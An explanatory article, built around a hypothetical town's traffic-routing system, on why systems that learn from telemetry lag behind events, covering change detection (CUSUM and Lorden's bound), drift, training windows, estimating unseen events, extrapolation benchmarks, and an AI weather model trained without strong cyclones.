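# Reacting to observed data and anticipating events in deployed decision systems

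## What is the difference between reacting to observed data and anticipating events?

Many automated systems decide what to do by learning from records of what has already happened. A navigation app uses the recent speeds of other people's cars, a shop's ordering software uses past sales, and a bank's fraud filter uses payments that investigators have confirmed as fraudulent. Such records are *telemetry*, measurements that a system collects automatically, usually from many users, about what is happening or has happened. Telemetry is a good guide on most days, because most days resemble earlier ones, but it is a poor guide to an event that has not yet affected the data, even when many people could have warned of it.

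In a hypothetical town, a football match ends at ten in the evening. It has been advertised for a month, so bars near the stadium have brought in extra staff and people who live off the ring road have put off their errands. The town's routing system has data only on car speeds, so the match can't affect its recommendations until traffic changes. At five to ten the ring road is nearly empty, and the system recommends it. By ten past, thousands of people are leaving the car parks and traffic on the ring road has slowed to walking pace. A few minutes later, after phones in the stuck cars have reported the low speeds, the system begins to send drivers another way.

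### The decision loop

The routing system runs a loop that many deployed systems share, and it loses some time at every step.

1. It measures. Phones report their positions at short intervals and the software works out speeds. There is nothing unusual to report until the cars have slowed down, so the loop starts behind the event.
2. It pools the measurements. One slow car may be a van whose driver is looking for a house number, so the system waits until several cars show the same thing. The time between a change in the world and the moment the system can tell it from noise is the *detection delay*.
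3. It fits a model to the pooled data, often on a timetable. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out servers and offers software that adds or removes them as demand changes. According to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, the forecasting mode of that software analyses up to 14 days of past load, forecasts the next 48 hours and renews the forecast every six hours. A surge that starts just after a renewal can therefore wait almost six hours to enter the forecast.
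4. It decides, and decisions may have fixed moments too. By default the AWS software adjusts the number of servers to the forecast at the start of each hour.
5. It acts. New servers need time to start up, which is why AWS lets customers launch them ahead of the forecast hour. A driver who has passed the last exit before the stadium can do nothing with a better route.
6. It measures again, and the new measurements mix the event with the system's own response. If the ring road clears, the crowd may have gone home, or the detour may have emptied the road while the car parks are still full.

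These delays add up, and until they have run out the advice stays wrong.

Engineers call this arrangement feedback control, and a home thermostat is the usual example. *Feedback Control*, a chapter in an open textbook from Engineering LibreTexts, gives time lag as the method's main disadvantage. The controller corrects a deviation only after it has appeared, so perfect control is impossible even in theory. The chapter lists as advantages that feedback works whatever the cause of the disturbance and needs no mathematical model of the process. For example, routing software can send drivers around slow traffic without knowing whether a burst water main or a football match caused it.

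### Reactive and anticipatory systems

A *reactive system* changes its decisions only after an event has altered its telemetry. An *anticipatory system* can change its decisions before then by using other knowledge. This knowledge is often *advance notice*, which is information about an event that is available before its effects appear in telemetry, such as a fixture list, a road-closure order, or a shop's promotion plan. An anticipatory system that has had no notice of a particular event will have to react to it.

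Forecasting research has a compact way to write the contrast. Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, divide a series of numbers into its history, up to the present moment, and its future. A classical statistical forecast estimates

P(future | history)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the forecast states how likely each possible course of the future is, given the past values of the series and nothing else. The alternative is to estimate

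P(future | history, context)

which states how likely each course is given the past values and also some further information about the situation. *Context* in this literature usually means written information that the model receives along with the numbers. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, call the two conditions "history-only" and "contextual", and one of their examples of context is a planned road closure.

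Suppose the town has speed records for 200 evenings, 20 of them with a match. The ring road jammed at ten on 18 of the match evenings and on 2 of the other 180. Until the cars stop, speeds on match evenings look the same as on other evenings, so a forecast from the speed records alone puts the chance of a jam tonight at 20 in 200, or 10 per cent. Given the fixture list, the chance is 18 in 20, or 90 per cent, if there is a match, and about 1 per cent if there is none. The 10 per cent forecast is correct on average over many evenings, but it combines two kinds of evening with very different risks.

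An anticipatory system needs context that contains information about particular upcoming events. Williams and colleagues use a broader test of relevance, counting context as relevant if, on average, a forecast that uses it has an error no larger than one that doesn't. Much of the context that passes this test has nothing to do with events. For example, a note that a series records solar power helps a model infer that output falls to zero at night, but it doesn't identify any particular event. Williams and colleagues treat what they call future information as a separate category. One of their examples is a cash machine that customers will be unable to reach on certain days, so withdrawals must drop to zero.

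Someone also has to find the context. *Dr-CiK* (2026) describes a version of the problem where the context does not come with the numbers, and the system must extract it from a collection of documents, only some of which are relevant to the forecast. In the stadium case, the fixture list is public, but it is on a football club's website, while the routing system gets its data from phones.

Knowing when a match ends is of little use without knowing roughly how many cars it will release, onto which streets, and for how long. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into two tasks: first reasoning correctly about how the context would affect the forecast, then producing numbers that apply the effect. In this setting, a system "understands" an event if it has usable knowledge of what the event will do, which implies nothing about consciousness. A one-row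 table instructing the software to keep through traffic off the ring road from 9:45 p.m. on match nights would qualify.

### What resembles anticipation

A system that reacts very quickly can seem to anticipate events. If the routing system cut its delays to a few seconds, drivers might hardly notice that it had waited for the jam, and for many purposes that would be good enough, but it still could not respond until a jam had formed. Feed-forward control, which Engineering LibreTexts also calls "anticipative" control, is a less obvious case. The controller measures a disturbance, predicts its effect and corrects for it in advance. For example, a thermostat with a sensor on the front door can turn up the heating when the door opens, before the room cools. Under the stricter definition above, the thermostat is still reacting, because the open door has already changed one of its measurements,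 although that measurement is closer to the cause than the room's temperature is. It would have advance notice if it could use a diary entry saying that the removal men were coming at nine.

Forecasts that look ahead by continuing the past are harder to tell apart from anticipation. A teaching page, Freie Universität Berlin's *Seasonal decompositon*, splits a series of measurements in the standard way:

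y = T + S + E

Here y is the measured value at a given time. T is the trend, a long-term rise or fall. S is the seasonal pattern, which repeats with a fixed and known period, and E is the remainder, or noise. Extrapolating a trend assumes that T will continue. Making the same assumption over a few hours is badly misleading outside the stadium, where traffic has been thinning since seven o'clock. Extending a line through those hours gives an even emptier road at ten.

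Seasonal forecasting is the most convincing imitation of anticipation, because a system that has learned a seasonal pattern does act before the event. After a few weeks of weekday rush hours, software can prepare for tomorrow's. AWS's *Choose your scaling method* calls this mode proactive, in contrast to the mode that responds to the current load, and in the ordinary sense of the word it is. But the forecast is derived entirely from earlier rush hours that had already altered the telemetry. One way to test for the difference is to move the event. Suppose the town's matches have always been on Saturdays and the league shifts one to a Tuesday. A system that has learned the weekly pattern diverts traffic on Saturday, when there is no match, and recommends the ring road on Tuesday. A system with the fixture list moves its detour to the new date. If matches follow no fixed period, a purely seasonal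 model leaves them in E, with the noise.

AWS offers a third mode for events whose dates are already known, in which a customer schedules a change in capacity for a stated time. Scheduled changes can also correct the learned forecast. AWS's *Override forecast values using scheduled actions* warns that the forecast may underestimate the servers needed for an upcoming marketing event, and tells the customer to set a higher minimum for those hours. Its example sets a minimum of three servers for eight hours from 5 p.m. on 19 May, then lowers the minimum to one. The override does not improve the forecast itself. A person supplies the knowledge of the event, so the anticipatory system consists of the person and the software together. The customer can also keep the benefits of feedback by leaving the responsive mode running in case three servers are too few.

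### Two questions that sort the cases

Whether an event of the same kind has been recorded before is a separate question from whether anyone could have known of this one in advance, and any combination of answers is possible. People often confuse the two by calling an event "unprecedented" when they mean that nobody could have seen it coming.

| | Someone could have known in advance | No one could have known in advance |
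|---|---|---|
| **The records contain this kind of event** | A league match ends at ten: *scheduled event* | A lorry overturns on the ring road |
| **The records contain nothing of the kind** | The town's first road charge starts on Monday: *first occurrence*, *scheduled event* and *unrecorded shift* | Criminals start to use a new method of card fraud and keep using it: *first occurrence* and *unrecorded shift* |

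A *scheduled event* is one whose time people know in advance, even if they don't know its effect. A *first occurrence* is an event of a kind not in the system's records. An *unrecorded shift* is a lasting change in the world that has begun or is about to begin but does not yet show in the data. The terms overlap, as the road charge shows. An unrecorded shift can also belong in the top row. If the council has lowered speed limits before and lowers another one tonight, the change is of a familiar kind, but the data does not yet include speeds under the new limit.

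The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has long treated planned special events as a planning problem of their own. FHWA's *Managing Travel for Planned Special Events* (2003) defines a planned special event as "a public activity with a scheduled time, location and duration" that may affect normal traffic. According to FHWA's *Planned Special Events Traffic Management*, public agencies typically have information on the place, time, duration and expected demand of such events, but not of traffic incidents, natural disasters and bad weather. In 2004, FHWA estimated that Los Angeles County alone had roughly 1,000 planned special events a year.

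Both questions have borderline cases. Bad weather is hard to class as a surprise, because a storm forecast gives some notice, though it is uncertain. The fraudsters knew what they were about to do, so "anyone" has to mean anyone who might have told the operator. Whether an event is the first of its kind depends on how broadly the kind is defined. The opening match at a new stadium is the first such event in the speed records of the surrounding streets, but football crowds have filled streets elsewhere many times. A system with records from other towns might therefore have some relevant data.

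Each cell needs a different remedy. For a league match, the routing software needs a link to the fixture list. For the overturned lorry, a system can do little better than react quickly. The road charge has a known date but no local record of its effect, so information about the effect has to come from elsewhere, such as another town's experience or an economist's estimate. The new fraud comes without notice or precedent, so much depends on the *fallback*, which is what a system does when it cannot rely on its normal decision rule.

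### Covariates, labels and drift

A *covariate* is a measured quantity, other than the target of the forecast, that helps to predict the target, as rainfall does for traffic speed. *Covariates*, a guide to the Darts forecasting library, distinguishes past covariates, whose values are available only up to the present, from future covariates, whose values are available ahead of time. Measured rainfall is a past covariate, while a rain forecast or the day of the week is a future one. Advance notice in numerical form, such as a column with a 1 for every match evening, must be a future covariate and extend as far ahead as the forecast. Some future covariates give no notice of an event. The day of the week, for example, is available years ahead but does not indicate that there is a match on Tuesday.

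A *label* is the correct answer for a single decision, and the *label delay* is the time between the decision and when that answer becomes known. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each input an arrival time for its label, which may be immediate, later, or infinite if the label never arrives. At any moment, the system can learn only from cases whose labels have arrived. If a routing system predicts that a journey will take twenty minutes, the label arrives when the journey ends. A bank may wait weeks for a cardholder to dispute a payment. No one observes how long the journey would have taken on a road the driver did not take, so the delay for that label is infinite.

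*Drift* is change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation it was trained to predict. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(y | X), the distribution of the answer y given those inputs, does not, from real drift, in which P(y | X) changes. Suppose a model predicts speed on the ring road from the number of cars. If a new housing estate puts more cars on the road, the inputs change, but a given number of cars still produces the same speed. If the council removes a lane, the same number of cars moves more slowly, and the relation the model learned no longer holds. Either change can happen abruptly, build up in small steps, or disappear and return. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use "data drift" for a change in the inputs and reserve "concept drift" for a change in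 the relation.

A larger disagreement is whether a planned change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an "unforeseeable" change in the process that generates the data. By that definition, the lost lane is not drift if the council published the order a month earlier. But a model that receives only car counts and speeds will still be wrong on the first morning, so a wider definition that includes planned changes is more useful for systems of this kind.

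## How long does a system stay wrong after conditions change?

Engineers can shorten most of the delays in a reactive system's decision loop, for example by having phones report more often or refitting the model hourly instead of every six hours. The detection delay is harder to shorten because measurements vary even when conditions haven't changed. Statisticians have worked out how many readings even the best detector needs to detect a change.

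Suppose the council in the hypothetical town removes a lane from the ring road overnight and the routing system isn't updated. Every hour, the system compares the average journey time on the road with the usual time for that hour and expresses the difference in standard deviations, a measure of ordinary hour-to-hour variation. These readings vary around 0 before the change and around 1 after it. But even when nothing has changed, about one reading in six is above 1, so a single reading above 1 isn't enough to show that the road has changed.

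### The cumulative-sum detector

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up pieces of evidence that are individually weak. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the procedure in a general form. For the ring road it works like this:

1. The operator names the two conditions to tell apart, here readings around 0 and readings around 1.
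2. The detector gives each new reading a score. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the reading is under the new condition, divided by how probable it is under the old one. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, the score is δ(x − δ/2), where x is the reading and δ is the size of the shift. For a shift of one standard deviation this comes to x − 0.5.
3. The detector adds the score to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.
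4. When the total reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The average score is −0.5 before the change, so the total keeps dropping back to zero, and +0.5 after it, so the total climbs. Without the reset, months of ordinary hours would push the total far below zero, and after a real change it would first have to climb back to zero.

Here is an invented run with a threshold of 5. The lane disappears just before hour 4.

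| Hour | Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 (alarm) |

None of these readings is unusual on its own. The highest is 2.0, which readings reach about once every two days in ordinary conditions. A detector that used only the latest reading, with a threshold set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 hours, would take 55 hours on average to detect the missing lane.

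Lowering a detector's threshold helps it catch a change sooner but also produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation that begins after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detector caught the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have caught it much sooner, but it would already have triggered a false alarm at observation 112.

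### The lower limit

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how good this trade can get. When false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

ln(g) / K

where ln is the natural logarithm, g is the mean number of observations between false alarms, and K is the information that each observation gives about the change. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least favourable moment, which for CUSUM is when the running total stands at zero. K is the average score after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal readings with a standard deviation of 1 it equals δ²/2. The formula has a simple reading in terms of CUSUM: a threshold of about ln(g) keeps false alarms down to the chosen rate, and the total climbs towards it by K per observation.

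With hourly data, one false alarm per 1,000 observations is about one every six weeks. At that rate, the detection delay is roughly 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) divided by K. A shift of one standard deviation gives K = 0.5 and a delay of about 14 observations, or 14 hours. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation gives K = 0.031 and a delay of about 221 observations, or nine days.

Lorden's bound is exact only in the limit, as false alarms become ever rarer, and it is too pessimistic at one false alarm per 1,000. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) later proved that Page's rule, CUSUM, is optimal at any false-alarm rate, so its delay is the true minimum. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computed this delay for three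 of the shifts below. The figure for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation comes from an approximation by David Siegmund, reproduced in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024). The approximation agrees with the computed values to within about 2 per cent.

| Shift, in standard deviations | ln(1,000)/K | Smallest possible worst-case delay | With hourly data |
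|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10.25 | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 | 31 hours |
| 0.25 | 221 | 83 | 3½ days |
| 0.1 | 1,382 | 243 | 10 days |

The gap arises partly because a threshold of ln(g) is stricter than necessary. For the one-standard-deviation shift, ln(g) is 6.9, but a threshold of 5.1 is enough. The formula is much better at predicting how the delay grows. It implies that making false alarms ten times rarer should add 4.6 observations to the delay for that shift. Moustakides and colleagues calculated a rise from 10.25 to 14.83.

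Real systems do worse than the table, because the table assumes that the operator knows both conditions exactly. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a detector works best on the shift size it is tuned to, and that a common default is one standard deviation. In tables from SAS, a statistical software maker, a detector with that default and about 930 observations between false alarms catches a shift of one standard deviation in 10.4 observations, but needs 142 to catch a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. In the hourly example, that is almost six days instead of three and a half.

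"Normal" may also cover a range of conditions, such as quiet and busy weeks. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the lower bound to such cases. K measures how far the new condition lies from the closest condition that still counts as normal, so a broader definition of normal leaves less information in each reading and lengthens the delay. Traffic is also similar from one hour to the next, so successive readings partly repeat the same evidence. If the reading is itself a confirmed answer, such as a verdict of fraud, the label delay adds to this delay.

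### Old data in the training window

After a detector raises an alarm, the system still has to learn the new level before it can forecast correctly. Many systems have no detector and refit their model to recent data at regular intervals. How quickly these systems recover depends on the *training window*, the stretch of past data they learn from.

Suppose the routing system predicts the ring road's journey time with a plain average of the last four weeks. One week after the road loses the lane, three of those four weeks are still old data, so the forecast has moved only a quarter of the way to the new journey time. It will take three more weeks to get there. A one-week window would already contain only new data, but its average would be noisier because it uses seven daily readings instead of 28.

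Simple arithmetic can weigh the two errors against each other. If daily readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of the average is

(share of old data × size of shift)² + 1 / (number of days)

The first term is bias from the old data and the second is noise. For a shift of one standard deviation, the error is 0.60 with a four-week window and 0.14 with a one-week window. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the four-week window is better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.14 for one week. The errors are equal at a shift of about 0.44 standard deviations. Google Maps moved to a shorter window in 2020, when lockdowns caused a large shift in traffic.

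Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before a break, which was the standard advice, can make a regression model's forecasts worse. Old data are worth keeping if the break is small, if it is so recent that few new data exist, or if the old data were less noisy than the new. The date and size of a break are usually unknown, and estimates of both tend to be poor. One remedy they propose is to average the forecasts from several estimation windows of different lengths.

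Other methods choose the window from the data. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) compares each long window with the shorter ones inside it. If their averages differ by more than noise would explain, the long window probably contains outdated data. Choosing the window this way helps reduce the error, but no choice removes it while conditions keep changing. When conditions drift by at most a fixed amount per period, the best achievable error scales with the cube root of that amount. If the drift slows to an eighth of its speed, that error halves and the best window becomes four times as long.

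Advance notice is useful even when it is incomplete. Pesaran and Timmermann find that knowing when a break happened can matter to a forecast even if the size of the break is unknown. If the council had sent the routing system only the date of the roadworks, the system could have started a fresh average that morning without waiting for an alarm. It would still have needed several days to learn how much slower the road had become.

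### Correcting forecasts after a break

*Differencing*, one of two quick repairs that need no new model, means forecasting the change from the latest value instead of the level. Suppose the average speed on the ring road at a given hour was 50 km/h, and losing a lane cuts it to 40. A forecast based on the old level is 10 km/h too high every day until someone refits it. A differenced forecast takes yesterday's speed and adds the usual day-to-day change, which is zero here. It is also 10 km/h too high on the first day, but on the second it starts from about 40 and is right on average.

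The other repair, *intercept correction*, keeps the old model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. If the model predicted 50 and the actual figure was 40, tomorrow's forecast becomes 50 − 10 = 40. In this simple case the two methods give the same forecast. A forecaster can also average the last few errors, which makes the correction steadier but slower to respond.

Both methods adapt quickly but add noise, because they treat yesterday's random variation as permanent. If daily speeds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, a forecast that uses the correct average has an expected squared error of 25. The differenced forecast has an expected squared error of 50, because it includes yesterday's random variation as well as today's. Differencing therefore doubles the squared error on ordinary days, but it is well worth using after the lane closure, when the uncorrected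 forecast has an expected squared error of 125.

Neither method prevents the first miss, because there is no error to correct until it happens. A brief event causes a second miss. If the lane closes for only one day, the corrected forecast is 10 km/h too high that day and 10 km/h too low the next.

### The case for faster reaction

An operator may have good reason to spend money on faster reaction rather than on anticipation. Like any feedback, reaction works whatever caused the change, and it responds only to things that have happened. A system that anticipates events might divert traffic for a match that has been called off, and an operator who tries to anticipate everything will act on many bad predictions.

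Collecting data from phones in more cars can also cut the delay a great deal. If the scatter in the hourly average comes from differences between individual cars, four times as many cars halve the standard deviation. A slowdown that was a quarter of a standard deviation becomes half of one, and the smallest possible delay falls from 83 hours to 31. With sixteen times as many cars, it falls to about ten. More cars don't reduce scatter caused by something they all share, such as rain. Splitting the same measurements into smaller batches gains little, because each batch is noisier.

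Updating a model selectively can cost less than retraining it on a fixed schedule. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed the deployment of a credit-risk model on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They compared retraining the model every year with a selective policy, which measured how far the data had drifted and then did nothing, adjusted the model's probability estimates, or retrained it. The selective policy cut the cost of updates by about 73 per cent, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank risky loans above safe ones.

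That saving depends on Rahman and Tabassum's assumption that retraining costs five times as much as an adjustment. They also drew the candidate thresholds from the drift observed over the whole period, which an operator in 2010 could not have known. More important for delay, every update took effect only in the following yearly window, so the old model still handled the current year's loans.

### When reaction is enough

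Reacting quickly is enough if the change outlasts the delay, the harm can be undone, and cases arrive one by one. The lost lane meets all three conditions because it stays closed for years, a bad route delays a driver by a few minutes, and data from the first day's drivers help everyone afterwards.

A response is no help if it comes after the change has ended. Classical change-point theory assumes that changes are permanent, but *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) treats temporary changes separately. Detectors find large shifts faster. In the SAS tables, the default detector catches a shift of three standard deviations in 2.6 observations. With hourly data, that is still too slow for a traffic jam that clears in two hours, and the correction sends drivers on an unnecessary detour when the road is already empty. With readings every two minutes, the same detector could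 catch the jam early enough to help most of the drivers.

Average delay is the wrong measure when the harm is permanent, because even a short delay can allow some harm. If a storm floods an underpass, a routing system that uses only speed data can't detect the flood until cars have stopped in the water. Faster sensing reduces how many cars follow, but it can't help the first ones. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly and doesn't eliminate it. Moustakides and colleagues calculated that, for a one-standard-deviation shift, allowing one false alarm per 100 observations instead of one per 1,000 shortens the delay from 10.25 observations to 5.85.

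Reaction uses early cases to improve decisions about later ones, so it only helps when cases are spread over time. A shop that reorders umbrellas every week can learn from a bad first week, but if it has to order the whole season's stock at once, it commits to every order before it records a sale. The same problem arises when software makes thousands of decisions at once. A system that makes one decision an hour makes about ten bad decisions during a ten-hour delay. If all 10,000 drivers ask for a route in the first hour, they all get the old advice, and a detector that reacts in the second hour is too late to help any of them.

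## Why can a model not learn a first occurrence from its own records?

A reactive system learns about a change from the first cases it gets wrong. To get those cases right, it would need information about the event's effects beforehand, but its records contain no example of an event that has never occurred. The records do contain some information about how likely such an event is.

### Estimating the chance of something new

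In 200 evenings of records, the ring road in the hypothetical town has never flooded. Such a record is quite likely even if the road floods now and then, so a count of zero floods doesn't show that the chance of one is zero. If the chance of a flood on any evening is p, the chance of 200 evenings without one is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 per cent. With any higher p, the chance of a clean record would be below 5 per cent, so about 1.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on p.

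For n evenings the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might take its risk to be zero. Evidence of safety builds up slowly under this rule. The town would need 30,000 evenings without a flood, or 82 years, to show that the road floods on fewer than 1 in 10,000 evenings.

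The rule of three only works for an event that someone has thought of. The *Good–Turing estimate* covers kinds of event that nobody has listed. It puts the chance that the next case is of a new kind at about

(number of kinds recorded exactly once) / (number of records)

Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing estimator during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely they were to pick one they had used before.

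Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* uses the example of a log of the first thousand birds seen in a garden, which might include 30 species, with 212 sparrows and 109 robins. If ten of those species appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. The estimate comes from treating each bird in turn as the latest arrival. Its species would be new only if the log contained no other bird of that species, which is true of ten birds in the thousand.

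McAllester and Schapire prove that the estimate is right on average to within 1/m, where m is the number of records. The estimate from a single log can be off by much more. For one log of 1,000 records, their upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 29 percentage points above the estimate, but this bound is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution. With a million records, it is less than one point above the estimate.

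The estimate also depends on how finely the log classifies causes. In a log of 500 traffic jams, 15 might have a cause that appears only once, which gives an estimated 3 per cent chance that the next jam will have a new cause. If the town records burst water mains and gas leaks together as "utility faults", some of the causes that appeared only once merge and the estimate falls, although something new is as likely as before to happen on the road.

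The proofs behind both methods assume that every record, past or future, is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. If all 200 evenings come from one dry summer, they provide almost no evidence about winter floods. A planned change breaks the assumption completely. Because the town has never had a road charge, the rule of three puts the chance of one on Monday at no more than 1.5 per cent, even though the council has already voted for it and the signs are up.

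### Forecasting outside the range of the data

Even with a correct probability for a new event, a model has to extrapolate to predict the event's effects, and different types of model extrapolate very differently.

Suppose the town's records cover match crowds of five sizes, measured by how many cars leave the car parks in the half hour after the final whistle. Nobody queued when there were 600, 900, 1,200 or 1,500 cars. With 1,800 cars, the last driver queued for six minutes. Next week's cup final will bring 4,500 cars.

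| Model | How it forecasts | Queue for the last driver |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Average of the most similar group of past matches | 6 minutes |
| Straight line | Extends the line that best fits the five matches | 14 minutes |
| Queue model | Road carries 50 cars a minute and the rest wait | 60 minutes |

A *decision tree* uses a series of yes-or-no tests to sort past cases into groups, then forecasts the average of the group a new case falls into. Here it might forecast no queue below 1,650 cars and a six-minute queue above that. It would also forecast six minutes for 45,000 cars, because any number above the largest on record falls into the same group. Programs such as XGBoost add up many trees but have the same limit, which is a problem for shops that use them to forecast record holiday sales.

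The straight line can predict values higher than any in the records, but its slope comes mostly from evenings when the road had spare capacity. The queue model assumes that the road carries at most 50 cars a minute and that the rest wait. In half an hour 1,500 cars get through, so 3,000 are still waiting when the last driver joins the queue, and they take another hour to clear.

The tree and the queue model both fit all five records perfectly, so the records can't show which is better, and neither could records of more matches with 1,800 cars or fewer. The reason to prefer the queue model is that people know cars queue when they arrive faster than a road can carry them. But such knowledge can be incomplete. If the queue backs up across a junction and the road carries only 30 cars a minute, the last driver waits two hours, and the queue model is also wrong by an hour.

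### WhatIf-Bench

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested extrapolation on a much larger scale. It took 100 series of measurements from simulators of data centres (OpenDC), power grids (GridLAB-D), road traffic (SUMO) and water networks (EPANET), then added events to them. In each event, one to five covariates move away from their normal values for a while, and the forecast quantity responds according to a fixed formula.

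Each task gives a model a history of up to 64 events and the future values of the covariates, and the model must forecast one more event. In a *Replay* task, the new event repeats the covariate values of a past one. The matching *Novel* task has the same history, but the new event's covariate values go beyond any in that history. For example, if a covariate had previously reached eight times its normal value, the Novel event typically sets it to 13 to 20 times normal. The team discarded tasks in which any event had too small an effect to measure, leaving 37,665 tasks.

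*Skill* is the percentage by which a model cuts the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100 per cent, and negative skill means the model did worse than the naive forecast. Skill ranged from 48 to 85 per cent on Replay tasks and from −7 to 50 per cent on Novel tasks. Every model had lower skill on Novel tasks than on Replay tasks.

| Model | Type | Replay skill | Novel skill |
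|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large language model | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large language model | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL | Forecasting model trained on many series | 80% | 24% |
| TimesFM-3 | Forecasting model trained on many series | about 75% | about 42% |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | Straight line | 49% | −7% |

XGBoost and linear regression, which learn only from the history in the task, lost almost all their skill on Novel events. Using them in a basic form doesn't fully explain this. Ashok and colleagues also tried 34 tuned variants and picked the best ones using the test answers, which gave the models an unfair advantage, but XGBoost still fell from 72 per cent to 16 per cent.

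The two language models lost their lead when events involved more covariates. With one covariate, both had a Novel skill of 75 per cent. With five, Claude's fell to 19 per cent and Gemini's to 15, below the 27 per cent of t0-gamma, the best specialised forecasting model. The number of covariates made little difference on Replay tasks, so the difficulty was working out their combined effect at new values.

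More past events helped on Novel tasks. Between the tasks with the fewest events and those with the most, Claude's skill rose from 24 to 58 per cent and linear regression's from −27 to 9 per cent. Part of this gain has other causes, because tasks with many events also tend to have shorter events and longer histories. When Ashok and colleagues compared tasks that differed only in the number of events, Claude gained about 12 points and TimesFM-3 about 5. On the traffic tasks, extra events made linear regression worse, because a straight line can pass close to one or two points on a curve but not to dozens.

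WhatIf-Bench is less realistic than the names of its simulators suggest. The simulators supply only the ordinary variation. The team wrote the formulas for the events by hand because the simulators often failed or behaved erratically at extreme settings. Some of these formulas give absurd results. In one formula for drivers' delay at a junction, setting a covariate to eight times its normal value adds about three and a half hours, and setting it to 13 times adds 37 days. Real drivers would not wait that long, but a forecast in which the delay levels off would score badly.

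WhatIf-Bench replaces the names of the variables with neutral labels, so the language models could not have used such common sense anyway. It tests extrapolation from numbers alone, which is what a system with only its own records has to do. The results don't show how well the same models would forecast if they knew that the numbers described traffic. Other tests, which include written context, address that question.

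In other ways the tasks are easier than real forecasting. The effects contain no noise, every covariate matters, and no event pushes a system into a different state, as when a power grid overloads. Most importantly, a Novel event is a larger version of something in the history. In a true first occurrence, such as the town's first road charge, the covariate has always been zero, so the history contains no information about its effect.

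### Cyclones missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used real weather to test whether a model can learn about extreme events from milder ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. They worked with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the global weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead.

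Sun and colleagues trained three versions of FourCastNet. The first was trained on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. The second was trained without any moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, since stronger storms have lower pressure. This cut the data by a quarter, so they trained the third version, a control, with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

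The full version and the control both forecast the storms fairly well. In the version trained without strong cyclones, a weak storm strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening when its pressure neared 988 hectopascals. When the forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, this version weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970 hectopascals, the Category 5 threshold, while this version stayed above 980 for all five days. A warning service that relied on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

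Standard accuracy checks would have missed the problem. The version trained without strong cyclones was as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones. It could forecast those paths because they depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without strong cyclones from just one ocean. The version without strong Western Pacific cyclones could still forecast Category 5 storms there to some extent, and it did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13. The version without strong North Atlantic cyclones also forecast that storms there would strengthen. Both versions had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

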